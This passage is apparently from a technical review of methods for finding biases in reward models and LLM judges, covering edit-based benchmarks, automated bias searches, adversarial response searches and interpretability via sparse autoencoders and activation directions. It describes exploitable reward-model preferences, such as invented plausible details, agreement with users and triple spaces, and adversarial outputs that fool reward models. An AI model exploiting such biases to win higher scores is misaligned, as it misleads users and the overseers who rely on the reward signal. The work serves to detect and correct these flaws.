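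The prompt printed for removing structure is identical to the one for sycophancy, an instruction for GPT-4o to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o did receive that prompt, both versions in a structure pair could have been structured, and the 89.5% would need another explanation.

### Controlled tests of LLM judges

Tests of LLM judges often use edited responses to check whether the judge favors a surface feature over quality. In an early test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* padded 23 answers with repetitive lists to see whether judges would prefer the padded versions. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) automated such edits for 12 types of bias.

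*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudgeBiasBench, which also covers 12 types of bias and includes reward models. It starts with pairs of responses for which people have already chosen the better one. For factors such as length, confident wording or attractive formatting, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash weakens the factor in the better response and strengthens it in the worse one. The benchmark keeps an edited pair only if a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still picks the response people chose. Other tests leave the responses alone and change the context, for example by adding that 90% of people prefer the worse response.

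The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Zhou and colleagues also report how often wrong verdicts become correct, so the accuracy after the edits can be calculated. The last two rows of the table are reward models, which were run only on the nine tests that apply to them.

| Evaluator | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias sensitivity rate |
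|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 47.6% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66.1% | 46.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 22.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 81.8% | 10.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 80.3% | 78.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | 83.1% | 68.9% | 23.3% |

The Llama reward model began with higher accuracy than the Skywork one but lost about six times as much, so its accuracy on ordinary pairs did not predict the drop. Prometheus, a model fine-tuned for judging, did worse than many of the general-purpose models.

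The bias sensitivity rate exaggerates the problem for the strongest judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to correct, even though every edit was meant to push it toward the wrong verdict. Many of these changes were probably close calls that any edit could have changed. Its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points, compared with 21.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

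The measured fall in accuracy could understate the true fall, however, because the benchmark dropped any pair in which an edit misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Gemini shares a bias with the other judges, this filter would remove some of the pairs that show the bias best.

No people rated the edited pairs, so Gemini judges in their place whether the better response is still better. The lack of human ratings matters most for edits to length, because cutting the better response can remove useful detail, and a judge may then be right to change its verdict.

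Other studies check their edits differently. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had six computer science graduate students compare 500 edited answers with the originals for factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality. Four of the paper's seven biases need no such check because the edit only adds a note before or after the unchanged answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether judges detect when a scientific claim has been made too broad, and includes control edits that change only the wording. A model from a different family checks that each control edit preserves the facts and scope. If a judge's scores change as much for the control edits as for the edits that broaden a claim, the judge is probably reacting to the rewriting itself.

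When questions have known answers, a judge's mistakes can be identified without human preferences. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations to wrong answers or presents them with equations and step headings, and leaves the correct ones plain. A judge may still pick the wrong answer because it could not solve the problem, so its verdict must be compared with its verdict on the unedited pair.

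### Untested factors, odd text and averages

A rewriting experiment measures only the factors someone chose to edit. He et al. tested how well Jiang et al.'s fixed list of 15 attributes explains individual choices. GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair, and only 19% to 23% of its picks, depending on the reward model, passed the add-and-remove test in both directions. When GPT-4o described the behaviour in its own words, 35% to 38% passed. Broad attributes such as "clarity" may miss what the reward model responds to, which is one reason researchers build systems such as *BiasScope* (2026) to search for new factors automatically.

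Some edits produce text that nobody would write. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether the user wanted folded clothes to be the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A reward model's score for that sentence is weak evidence of how the model treats negative sentiment in normal responses. They looked for such cases by reading samples, and used only datasets where the attribute being changed made sense throughout.

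Even a correct average can hide opposite effects. If headings add 0.8 points to technical answers and subtract 0.8 from replies to grieving users, a dataset with equal numbers of both gives an average effect of zero. A developer would conclude that headings don't affect the score, but an assistant trained with that reward model would learn to use them in technical answers and avoid them when replying to grieving users. Reber and colleagues also found that removing a factor from responses that have it can change the score by a very different amount than adding it to responses that lack it.

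Separate averages for each kind of prompt would reveal such differences, but they need more data than most of these studies have. Bharadwaj and colleagues had 100 pairs per factor. Splitting them into four kinds of prompt would leave 25 pairs in each, and a skew rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

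## Automated searches for reward-model biases

Some recent methods use a language model to propose new factors, then rewrite responses to test which factors change the score.

### An evolutionary search

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) look for factors that raise a reward model's score but that people would dislike. Asking people about hundreds of candidates would be slow and expensive, so they use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge instead.

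Each factor has two bias strengths. The reward model's is the factor's average effect on the score. The judge's is a win rate, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with the factor, counting ties as half. A factor is a bias if the reward model's bias strength is above 0 and the judge's is below 0.5. For example, if ending with a joke raises the score by 0.3 on average and the judge prefers the joking version in 20 of 100 pairs, with no ties, ending with a joke is a bias with strengths of 0.3 and 0.2.

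The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking for the assistant's opinion of politicians, because a reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. In a preliminary test of seven kinds of formatting, the reward model favoured only bold text on a broad mix of prompts, but on how-to questions it also strongly favoured lists.

For each topic, six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores first, so the answers the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. This encourages the language model to propose undesirable features. They also don't tell the language model that they are looking for reward-model biases,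 since it might then just list the well-known ones. After grouping similar proposals, they keep 64.

GPT-5 mini then adds each candidate factor to answers to a small batch of prompts, and these edits are used to measure the factor's two bias strengths. Choosing which candidates to keep requires weighing the two strengths against each other. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate beats form the Pareto frontier.

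Suppose three candidates raise the reward by 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, with judge win rates of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20. The first raises the reward most and the second has the lowest win rate, so both are on the frontier. The third is not, because the second beats it on both measures. The method keeps the candidates on the frontier, then repeats the process with the remaining candidates until it has 16.

A language model then uses the results so far to write four variations of each remaining candidate, and the next round selects from both the variations and the originals. After five rounds, ten of the 320 candidates remain.

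Wang and colleagues validate these ten factors on new prompts, with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each rewriting the answers. Using three models makes it less likely that an effect comes from one model's rewriting habits. A factor passes if both bias strengths meet their thresholds and are statistically significant after correcting for the number of candidates. Wang and colleagues then manually remove duplicates and any factors they don't think people would dislike.

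### From a typo to triple spaces

The most surprising bias involved triple spaces between words and came from questions about political events and politicians. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a factor, which became triple spaces after three rounds of variation.

| Round | Factor | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
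| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | More space than usual between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two factors were not biases, since the reward model penalized them too. They probably survived because the judge penalized them so heavily that few other candidates could beat them outright. A search that dropped every factor the reward model penalized would have lost this line in the first round. The fall from 0.91 to 0.41 may be partly chance, because each round used a different batch of prompts.

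None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so no correlational study of those answers could have found the reward model's preference for them. The edit also isolates this preference unusually well because it changes no words. On other topics, the reward model showed the same preference more often than not when users wanted ordinary text. But an assistant trained with this reward model might never learn to use triple spaces, because assistants rarely write them and training would have few chances to reward them.

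### The results for one reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which ranked first on *RewardBench 2* at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, and reporting the results of a web search that never took place.

On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. An effect counted only if it appeared with at least two of the three rewriting models.

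The most worrying result came from questions about events that never happened. For these, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with a short quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they hand-wrote a new factor for specific invented details that are not obviously false. Adding these details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 2.52-point gap corresponds to a predicted 93% chance, approximately, that people would choose the invented version.

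The quotation was therefore a special case of a more general bias that the search had not described. Wang and colleagues recommend reading the rewritten pairs before relying on a description.

Those pairs also raise doubts about some other candidates. Many of the sampled answers in them are flat refusals. In one, a user asks how to get out of a speeding ticket and the reply is "I can't help with this." The rewriting model added a sentence about common mistakes that get speeders caught, which lengthened the reply from 5 words to 29 despite instructions to keep the length about the same. A reward model that prefers almost any addition to a bare refusal would seem to have many separate biases. The candidates include several such additions, such as suggesting a mental health professional to someone distressed by a conspiracy theory. People might well approve of that one, so calling it a bias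 depends heavily on the stand-in judge.

To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each edited answer with the original instead of with a second rewrite. Their estimates therefore lack RATE's correction for side effects, such as tidying that all three rewriting models might do. This comparison also requires the originals to lack the factor being tested. The originals had no triple spaces, but 33% of them already praised the user's vigilance, another of the 17 candidates. Including those answers probably makes the estimated effect of such praise too small.

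### How much the search misses

Finding nothing in 13 topics could mean that the reward model has no biases there or that the search missed them. Wang and colleagues tested the search on biases they had planted. They made two versions of an ordinary reward model, one that added a bonus to responses with a chosen feature and one that subtracted the same amount. Both versions also added random noise. The features were section headers, lists, and opening with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly".

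The language model often proposed the right feature even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Recall depended much more on how common the feature was in the sampled answers than on the size of the bonus. It was highest when many answers had the feature and many did not, because this step, like WIMHF, relies on features that vary between answers.

With only ten trials per condition, even a recall of 80% would have a 95% interval of 49% to 94%. Any language model would also associate the planted features with chatbots, so the model proposing biases might have named them without learning much from the scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that success with such a weak signal suggests the proposals don't depend strictly on the scores. A less familiar planted bias would be a harder test.

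The test also covers only the first step, in which the language model proposes candidates. Later rounds can find factors that no sampled answer contains, as they did with triple spaces. To measure the benefit of these rounds, Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each tested 320 candidates. They scored each search by adding up the strengths of the biases it found, with a discount for biases that resembled stronger ones. Five rounds scored highest, followed by three rounds, then a single round with no selection. But they ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any biases to compare.

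### A similar search for LLM judges

*BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for biases in LLM judges. It starts with seven known biases and has a large model, Qwen2.5 72B, rewrite the worse response in each pair to show one of them. The judge then explains its wrong verdicts at length, and the large model reads the explanations for signs of new biases.

The method tests each new bias on 620 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one objectively correct answer and one wrong answer. The large model rewrites every wrong answer to show the bias, and the method keeps the bias if the judge then makes more mistakes than it did on the original pairs. The method needs no stand-in judge to decide what is undesirable, because picking a wrong answer is a mistake whatever people's tastes are. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges, and the judges' error rates rose by an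 average of 6.9 percentage points.

These counts are probably too high. Any increase in errors is enough to keep a bias, so a rewrite with no real effect would pass about half the time. The same pairs are also used to both select and measure the biases, which exaggerates the average increase.

Length may also explain part of the effect. In a separate check on other data, the rewrites raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 24.9% to 46.4%. When the researchers cut the rewritten responses back to their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. They reasonably take the remaining 3-point increase as evidence that length is not the whole explanation, but most of the increase disappeared. Cutting off the end of a response can remove the planted bias along with the extra words, so the check can't show how much of the increase was due to length.

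### Training a model to explain single choices

A factor that affects a reward model's preferences across a topic may not explain why it preferred one particular response to another. To explain individual preferences, He and colleagues train a small language model called RewardExplainer, using the reward model's own scores to determine which explanations are right.

The training has two stages. In the first, GPT-4o writes explanations, such as "uses bullet points or labels for clarity", for 4,825 pairs of responses that the reward model has scored, and the small model learns to imitate them. In the second, the small model writes several explanations for each of 4,000 pairs, and GPT-5.4 mini edits the responses to test each explanation. An explanation passes both tests if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing it from the higher-scoring response reduces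 its score.

He and colleagues then train the explainer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The preferred texts are explanations that passed both tests, and the rejected texts are explanations that failed at least one. The trained explainer can explain a new pair without rewriting.

The final evaluation used 300 new pairs with three explanations each. The table shows the share of explanations that passed both tests. The ranges cover three explainers with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, and the contrastive explanations come from Jiang and colleagues' fixed list of 15 attributes.

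| Reward model | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | Explainer, imitation only | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (Llama 3) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 31.8–33.0% | 44.4–48.4% |
| Skywork V2 1.7B | 23.1% | 35.0% | 25.5–27.7% | 38.0–41.4% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 19.2% | 38.1% | 35.9–39.9% | 42.9–45.3% |

Imitating GPT-4o roughly matched GPT-4o's own results or did worse. The second stage, learning from the reward model's scores, improved results in every case. On RM-Mistral, the gain over GPT-4o was 5.6 to 6.8 points across three training runs with different random seeds.

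Even so, only 48.4% of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests. The rest named a behaviour that failed to move the score as predicted in at least one direction.

The same explainer did much better on an easier test, in which a language model read each explanation and picked the response that fitted it better. It picked the reward model's preferred response 91.6% of the time. Most of the explanations therefore describe a real difference between the two responses, but often not the one that led to the reward model's preference. Someone reading the explanations would have no way to tell which ones give the actual reason.

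Passing these tests is also fairly weak evidence for an explanation, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If edits moved scores up or down at random, an explanation would pass each test half the time and both a quarter of the time. He et al. used random edits to check the quality of their rewrites, but not to measure how often an unrelated edit passes.

One of the printed examples shows how an edit can pass for the wrong reason. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the explanation for why one response is better is that it invites the user to specify the type of wave. The worse response ends with an irrelevant question about waves on the moon. Replacing that question with the invitation raised the worse response's score by 2.47 points. Removing the invitation from the better response lowered its score by only 0.31, so some of the 2.47-point rise may come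 from deleting the irrelevant question.

Other explanations are more informative. RM-Mistral gave 4.8 points to a step-by-step solution of 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 that concluded v = 24, and 2.4 points to a bare answer of v = 4. Both answers are wrong; the correct value is v = −1. Removing the steps from the first response lowered its score by 3.6 points, and adding steps to the second raised its score by 1.3. The reward model evidently rewarded showing steps even though they led to a wrong answer.

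To find biases, He and colleagues looked at 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 grouped the results into six behaviours, including padding, polished wording and repeating details from the user's question. He and colleagues later used these behaviours to retrain the reward model. Comparing the reward model with human choices ties the search more directly to disagreement with people than comparing it with a stand-in judge. But people may like polished wording as much as the reward model does and have rejected the response for another reason.

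### Describing a reward model with a rubric

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from OpenAI that summarises a reward model's preferences in a single rubric. A language model writes candidate rubrics, an LLM judge applies them to pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning favours the rubrics that bring the judge's preferences closest to the reward model's.

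One reward model was trained on the choices of raters similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. Its rubrics favoured accepting the user's premise and sounding confident, and ranked concrete output such as code above accuracy. Another reward model, trained on policy experts' choices, had rubrics that favoured short refusals and penalised invented details. The two groups saw different prompts and responses, so the raters may not explain all of the difference.

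The rubrics for the first group matched about 76% of the reward model's choices. This figure measures only how well the rubrics predict those choices, because Sodhi and colleagues did not edit any responses to see whether the score changed. Some of the agreement may also come from the judge's existing preferences rather than the rubrics.

### Scoring every one-word answer

All of these methods need a language model to propose the right factor. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by having ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

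One small reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violent criminals, but also to "blacks". Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may teach reward models to give lower scores to any mention of groups that often appear in hateful text.

Most of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words, even though how common a word is has little to do with whether it is a good answer. The effect was still significant in five models after controlling for how positive or negative each word is, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever.

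The models' scores for the "worst" question were also not the reverse of their scores for the "best" question. Many tokens scored low on both, and a few, such as "depends", scored high on both.

Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They had the reward models score about 7,500 items from the site, which had collected 1.8 million comparisons. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between a model and people, and 0.55 between two models. People ranked the universe first, and the models ranked it 320th on average. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and 5,913th for the models, and "Black people" was about 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models.

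The site's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, so some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. But the models all received the same text and still differed considerably. Models were more alike if they ranked similarly on the original RewardBench leaderboard and, to a lesser extent, if they were built on the same language model. A follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, also studied ten open reward models and traced differences in their values to the language models they started from.

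A complete scan covers every possible answer, but it is practical only for very short ones. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens already allows about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues searched by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The highest-scoring results were often ungrammatical and full of emoji.

### Adversarial searches

Other researchers search directly for full-length responses that a reward model gets wrong. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The training reward is

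R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is a weight that is usually above 1. This applies only when R₁ is higher than the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise, the language model gets a much lower reward, so it can't succeed just by writing something both reward models dislike.

The second reward model is meant to catch bad responses, but it does this well only in extreme cases. In a test that used a third reward model's scores to measure quality, the correlation between quality and the first two models' disagreement was −0.70 for adversarial responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones. The method can't find flaws that both reward models share, since a response that both overrate gets no credit for disagreement.

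More than 80% of the attacks succeeded against three leading reward models, one of which has 340 billion parameters. Some of the winning responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also look for good responses that get low scores. They start with a language model trained to write responses that people prefer. At each step, the method takes the model's most likely next tokens and favours the one that gives the text so far the lowest reward. The result should be a good response that the reward model underrates. To find overrated responses, they use a model trained to write responses that people reject and favour the tokens with the highest reward.

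They compared this with Jiang and colleagues' method of editing responses along named attributes. Attribute edits found bad responses that scored too high, but few good ones that scored too low, probably because blind spots vary between reward models and a general list of attributes may not cover them.

Adversarial searches produce examples without descriptions of what is unusual about them. Someone has to read the responses to notice that punctuation is missing, and may miss other oddities in them. Developers can still add the examples to the training data, as both groups did. But to learn whether the missing punctuation raised the score, they would have to remove the punctuation from ordinary responses and score them again.

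## Evidence from inside reward models and judges

Rewriting a response may change more than the factor being tested. Researchers who have a model's weights can instead keep the text the same and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a response. If removing the part of the activations that represents hedging raises the score of a hedged answer, the model was using that part to compute the score, which a correlation between the two cannot show.

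Some developers avoid the search for factors by building reward models whose scores are made up of named factors from the start.

### Reward models with named dimensions

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, which rates a response on 19 dimensions, including helpfulness, correctness, safety and code readability. They froze the weights of an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3 8B and added a layer that converts the model's final activations into the 19 ratings. They fitted this layer to ratings that people or language models had given in eight datasets.

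A second small network reads only the prompt and gives each dimension a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety can therefore count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. The reward is

R = Σ gᵢ (rᵢ − λᵢv)

where rᵢ is the rating on dimension i, gᵢ is that dimension's weight for this prompt, v is the rating for verbosity, and λᵢ sets how much of the verbosity rating to subtract.

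Suppose a response gets 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.5 for verbosity, with λ at 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety. The corrected ratings are 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, helpfulness contributes 0.42 and safety 0.24, for a reward of 0.66.

This breakdown is exact, but the dimensions' names may not describe what they reward. A dimension called "helpfulness" predicts the helpfulness ratings in one dataset, so if those raters gave longer answers higher ratings, the dimension rewards length. The formula includes the subtraction because most of the ratings were highly correlated with verbosity. The ArmoRM team chose each λ to bring that correlation to zero on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but a correlation can remain on other kinds of prompt. Like style control, the subtraction can also remove credit for quality, since better answers are sometimes longer.

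ArmoRM has two helpfulness dimensions, each from a different dataset. About 200 people in the United States rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated the other, using different rubrics, so the team kept the dimensions separate. Most of the other dimensions also come from a single dataset. For example, ArmoRM was trained to rate code readability only on answers to coding questions, but it also gives poems a readability rating.

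The weights are also easy to misread. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that combine 20 unnamed scoring components in a similar way. A large weight shows that a component matters for a prompt, but not which response it favours. They therefore multiplied each weight by the difference between the component's scores for the two responses. If correctness has a weight of 0.7 but the responses differ by only 0.02, it contributes 0.014 to the gap between their total scores. If safety has a weight of 0.2 and the responses differ by 0.3, it contributes 0.06, more than four times as much.

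*Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) averages scores on five dimensions, giving each a fixed weight of one fifth. This makes the overall rating easier to interpret, but safety counts as much for an algebra question as for one about explosives.

### A reward as a sum of learned features

Using named dimensions requires people or models to rate many responses on each one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces SARM, a reward model that doesn't need these ratings because it learns from ordinary preference pairs. SARM's sparse autoencoder is part of the reward model, whereas WIMHF applied one to embeddings from a separate model.

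Zhang and colleagues first trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 as it read 50 million sequences of web text. They used only the activations at the last token of each sentence, which can reflect the whole sentence rather than a single word. Next, they discarded all the layers above the middle one, attached the autoencoder's encoder and froze it. Each feature has a single weight, and the reward is

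r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

where zᵢ is how active feature i is at the end of the response and wᵢ is its weight. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama there are 65,536 features, but the encoder sets all except the 192 strongest to zero. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the weights and the remaining layers of Llama.

The score gap between responses A and B is the sum of wᵢ(zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)) over all features, so each term is one feature's contribution. Suppose a feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.5 and an activation of 4 in A and 1 in B. It contributes −1.5 to the gap. If all the other features together contribute +1, B scores 0.5 higher than A. Without the harmful advice feature, A would score 1 higher than B.

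The weights that Zhang and colleagues report look sensible. GPT-4o described each feature based on texts that activated it. Features described as calculations and programming or as ethical considerations have positive weights, and those described as offensive language or harmful advice have negative weights.

The texts fit the descriptions less well. One of the three examples for "ethical considerations" is a stock offer to answer further questions. A sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Because SARM reads only the end of a response, some of these features may respond to typical closing lines. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

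Wang, Mu and colleagues tested SARM's descriptions on new examples from two preference datasets. The average fidelity was 0.063 on one and 0.162 on the other, compared with 0.202 and 0.232 for WIMHF. When they removed features one at a time, the preferred response changed in only 0.66% and 1.40% of the pairs in which the removed feature was strongest. They ran SARM only once, and they were comparing it with their own method. Still, the result suggests that a typical SARM score depends on many small contributions, most of them poorly described, so breaking the score into an exact sum of 192 terms explains little.

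Training may be part of the problem, because the encoder stays frozen while the layers beneath it learn to activate whatever features raise the scores of preferred responses. A feature that represented one idea in Llama may therefore represent something else in the finished reward model.

Zhang and colleagues also tried changing a preference by editing one weight. They chose a safety feature using the method from *SAFER* (2025), which ranks features by how differently they activate on chosen and rejected responses. When they multiplied the feature's weight by a constant, scores rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts in *RewardBench 2* and barely changed in a comparison group of all other responses. They conclude that the features are causally controllable, but the experiment mainly shows where this one is active, because changing a weight in a weighted sum must change the score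 wherever its feature is active. The comparison group could also hide an unwanted rise in scores for rejected answers to safety prompts, because it combined them with every response to other prompts.

SARM's accuracy is good for its size. The version built from half of the 8B Llama scored 73.6 on *RewardBench 2*, against 71.8 for an ordinary reward model based on the full Llama. But a version with a randomly initialised layer in place of the trained encoder still scored 68.4, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

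*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses existing autoencoders and leaves the language model unchanged. It counts how often each feature is active in preferred and in rejected responses, and scores the feature by the difference. A feature active in 30% of preferred responses and 12% of rejected ones scores 0.18. The method keeps the 128 features with the highest scores and the 128 with the lowest. It then measures how far a new response's activations point in each of these 256 directions, and a small neural network converts the measurements into a score for the response.

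With about 1,000 labelled training examples, SparseRM was more accurate than most of the reward models that Liu and colleagues compared it with, and it had less than 1% as many trainable parameters. However, it is harder to interpret than SARM. Its final network has a hidden layer, so a direction can raise the score of one response and lower that of another. Its measurements are also not sparse, because a response's activations usually point at least slightly along a direction even when the corresponding feature is off. SparseRM still picks its features by correlation.

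### Looking inside an existing preference model

SARM and SparseRM are new reward models, so their features can't explain the scores of a reward model that a developer already uses. Riggs and Brinkmann's *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) was an early attempt to explain an existing model's scores. They trained autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers of a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. Removing every feature in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients and then removed the 300 features with the largest estimates, one by one.

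One feature was active when a response said "I don't know". Removing it raised the reward for one such response from 4.79 to 6.02. The rival response's reward didn't change because the feature wasn't active on it. Other features lowered the reward for web addresses and repeated text. The reward model scored answers containing a made-up web address below an unrelated fact about Paris. It also gave much higher scores to replies that told users they were right and the assistant was wrong.

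Removing these features moved the reward in the expected direction but often left much of the difference unexplained. For web addresses, removing the five strongest features together did not account for the full difference. Riggs and Brinkmann also studied only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, out of about 155,000, so they would have missed features that matter in closer comparisons.

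A reader asked whether finding such crude preferences required an autoencoder, since developers already read high-scoring responses and test their guesses by editing them. Riggs replied that features can reveal an edit's side effects. For example, someone who shortens a response may also delete its final full stop, which a change in a punctuation feature would show. This is a practical advantage over editing alone, but the study didn't compare the two approaches. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also began by searching for undesirable features this way, but report that it was less fruitful.

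### Removing a bias direction

If researchers already suspect a factor, they can look for it without an autoencoder. *One Bias After Another* examined five reward models, four of them recent and one an older model based on DeBERTa. To find a direction for hedging, it took answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the same answers without the hedge. It subtracted the average final-layer activations of the plain answers from those of the hedged ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction p. To remove it from a response's activations h, the method computes

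h − (p·h)p

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, (3, 4), and p is (1, 0). Removing p leaves (0, 4). If the reward model multiplies the two numbers by −0.5 and 1 and adds the results, the score rises from 2.5 to 4, so the hedge had lowered the score by 1.5 points. If the first multiplier were 0, the score would be 4 with or without p. The activations would still contain information about hedging, but the score wouldn't depend on it.

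The test for length used school maths problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, either in its original form (171 words on average) or in a padded version (477 words). The table shows how often it preferred the correct answer.

| Reward model | Original correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
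| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model performed at chance unless the correct answer was longer. The four recent ones penalised padding so much that they often preferred a wrong answer. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in four models but had no significant effect on Skywork Llama 8B.

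Hedging gave the clearest result. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. After removal, adding the hedge changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points. The reward models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list of options. On multiple-choice maths questions, removal cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points but didn't help Skywork Llama 8B. When the options were listed in a sentence instead, removal narrowed the gap in Skywork Llama 8B's accuracy between the first and last positions from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

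A direction can also carry useful information. In a test where answers ended with a stated confidence level, fully removing the direction raised the correlation between Skywork Qwen 8B's preferred confidence level and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B. Editing activations therefore has its own side effects, even though it leaves the text unchanged.

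Excessive agreement with the user was hard to remove. When users suggested a wrong answer to questions that a reward model had otherwise got right, it agreed with them in 24% to 63% of cases. On one set of knowledge questions, removing the agreement direction from the AllenAI model reduced this rate from 50.0% to 36.2%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a user's right answer to a question it had otherwise got wrong, from 82.6% to 37.2%. A linear classifier had trouble distinguishing agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones in the activations, which would explain why reducing one also reduced the other.

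*One Bias After Another* also classes sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as resistant. The correlation between reward and how typical a response was of a given language model averaged about 0.1 and reached 0.37. The evidence that this bias is harder to remove is weaker. In four of the five reward models, removing one direction left a classifier barely able to detect style (an AUC of about 0.54). Removal worked no better for length, which the paper classes as a simple bias.

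In *RewardBench 2*, the four recent models gave higher scores to longer responses, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, although they had penalised padded maths answers. Removing the length direction learned from maths raised these correlations slightly, but lowered DeBERTa's from 0.61 to 0.07. Length bias is evidently not a single preference, and removing a direction found on one task may increase the bias on another.

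These tests define bias relative to correct answers rather than human preferences. They can show that a reward model penalises a correct answer for hedging, but they don't measure how much human raters would have penalised the same hedge.

### How two judges arrive at a rating

LLM judges produce ratings as text, so there is no final weighted sum to break down. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) traced how two models trained for judging, Themis and Prometheus, rate summaries of news articles. Each model has 32 layers. In each layer, attention moves information between words, and a component called the MLP processes the information at each word.

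GPT-4o added one error to each summary, such as a misspelling, a wrong tense or a changed name or number. Vasava and Jiang ran the judge on the damaged summary but replaced the output of one component with its output from the clean summary. They measured how much of the original result came back:

(patched − damaged) / (clean − damaged)

If the clean summary gets an expected rating of 4.2 and the damaged one 3.2, a replacement that brings the rating to 3.7 has an effect of 0.5.

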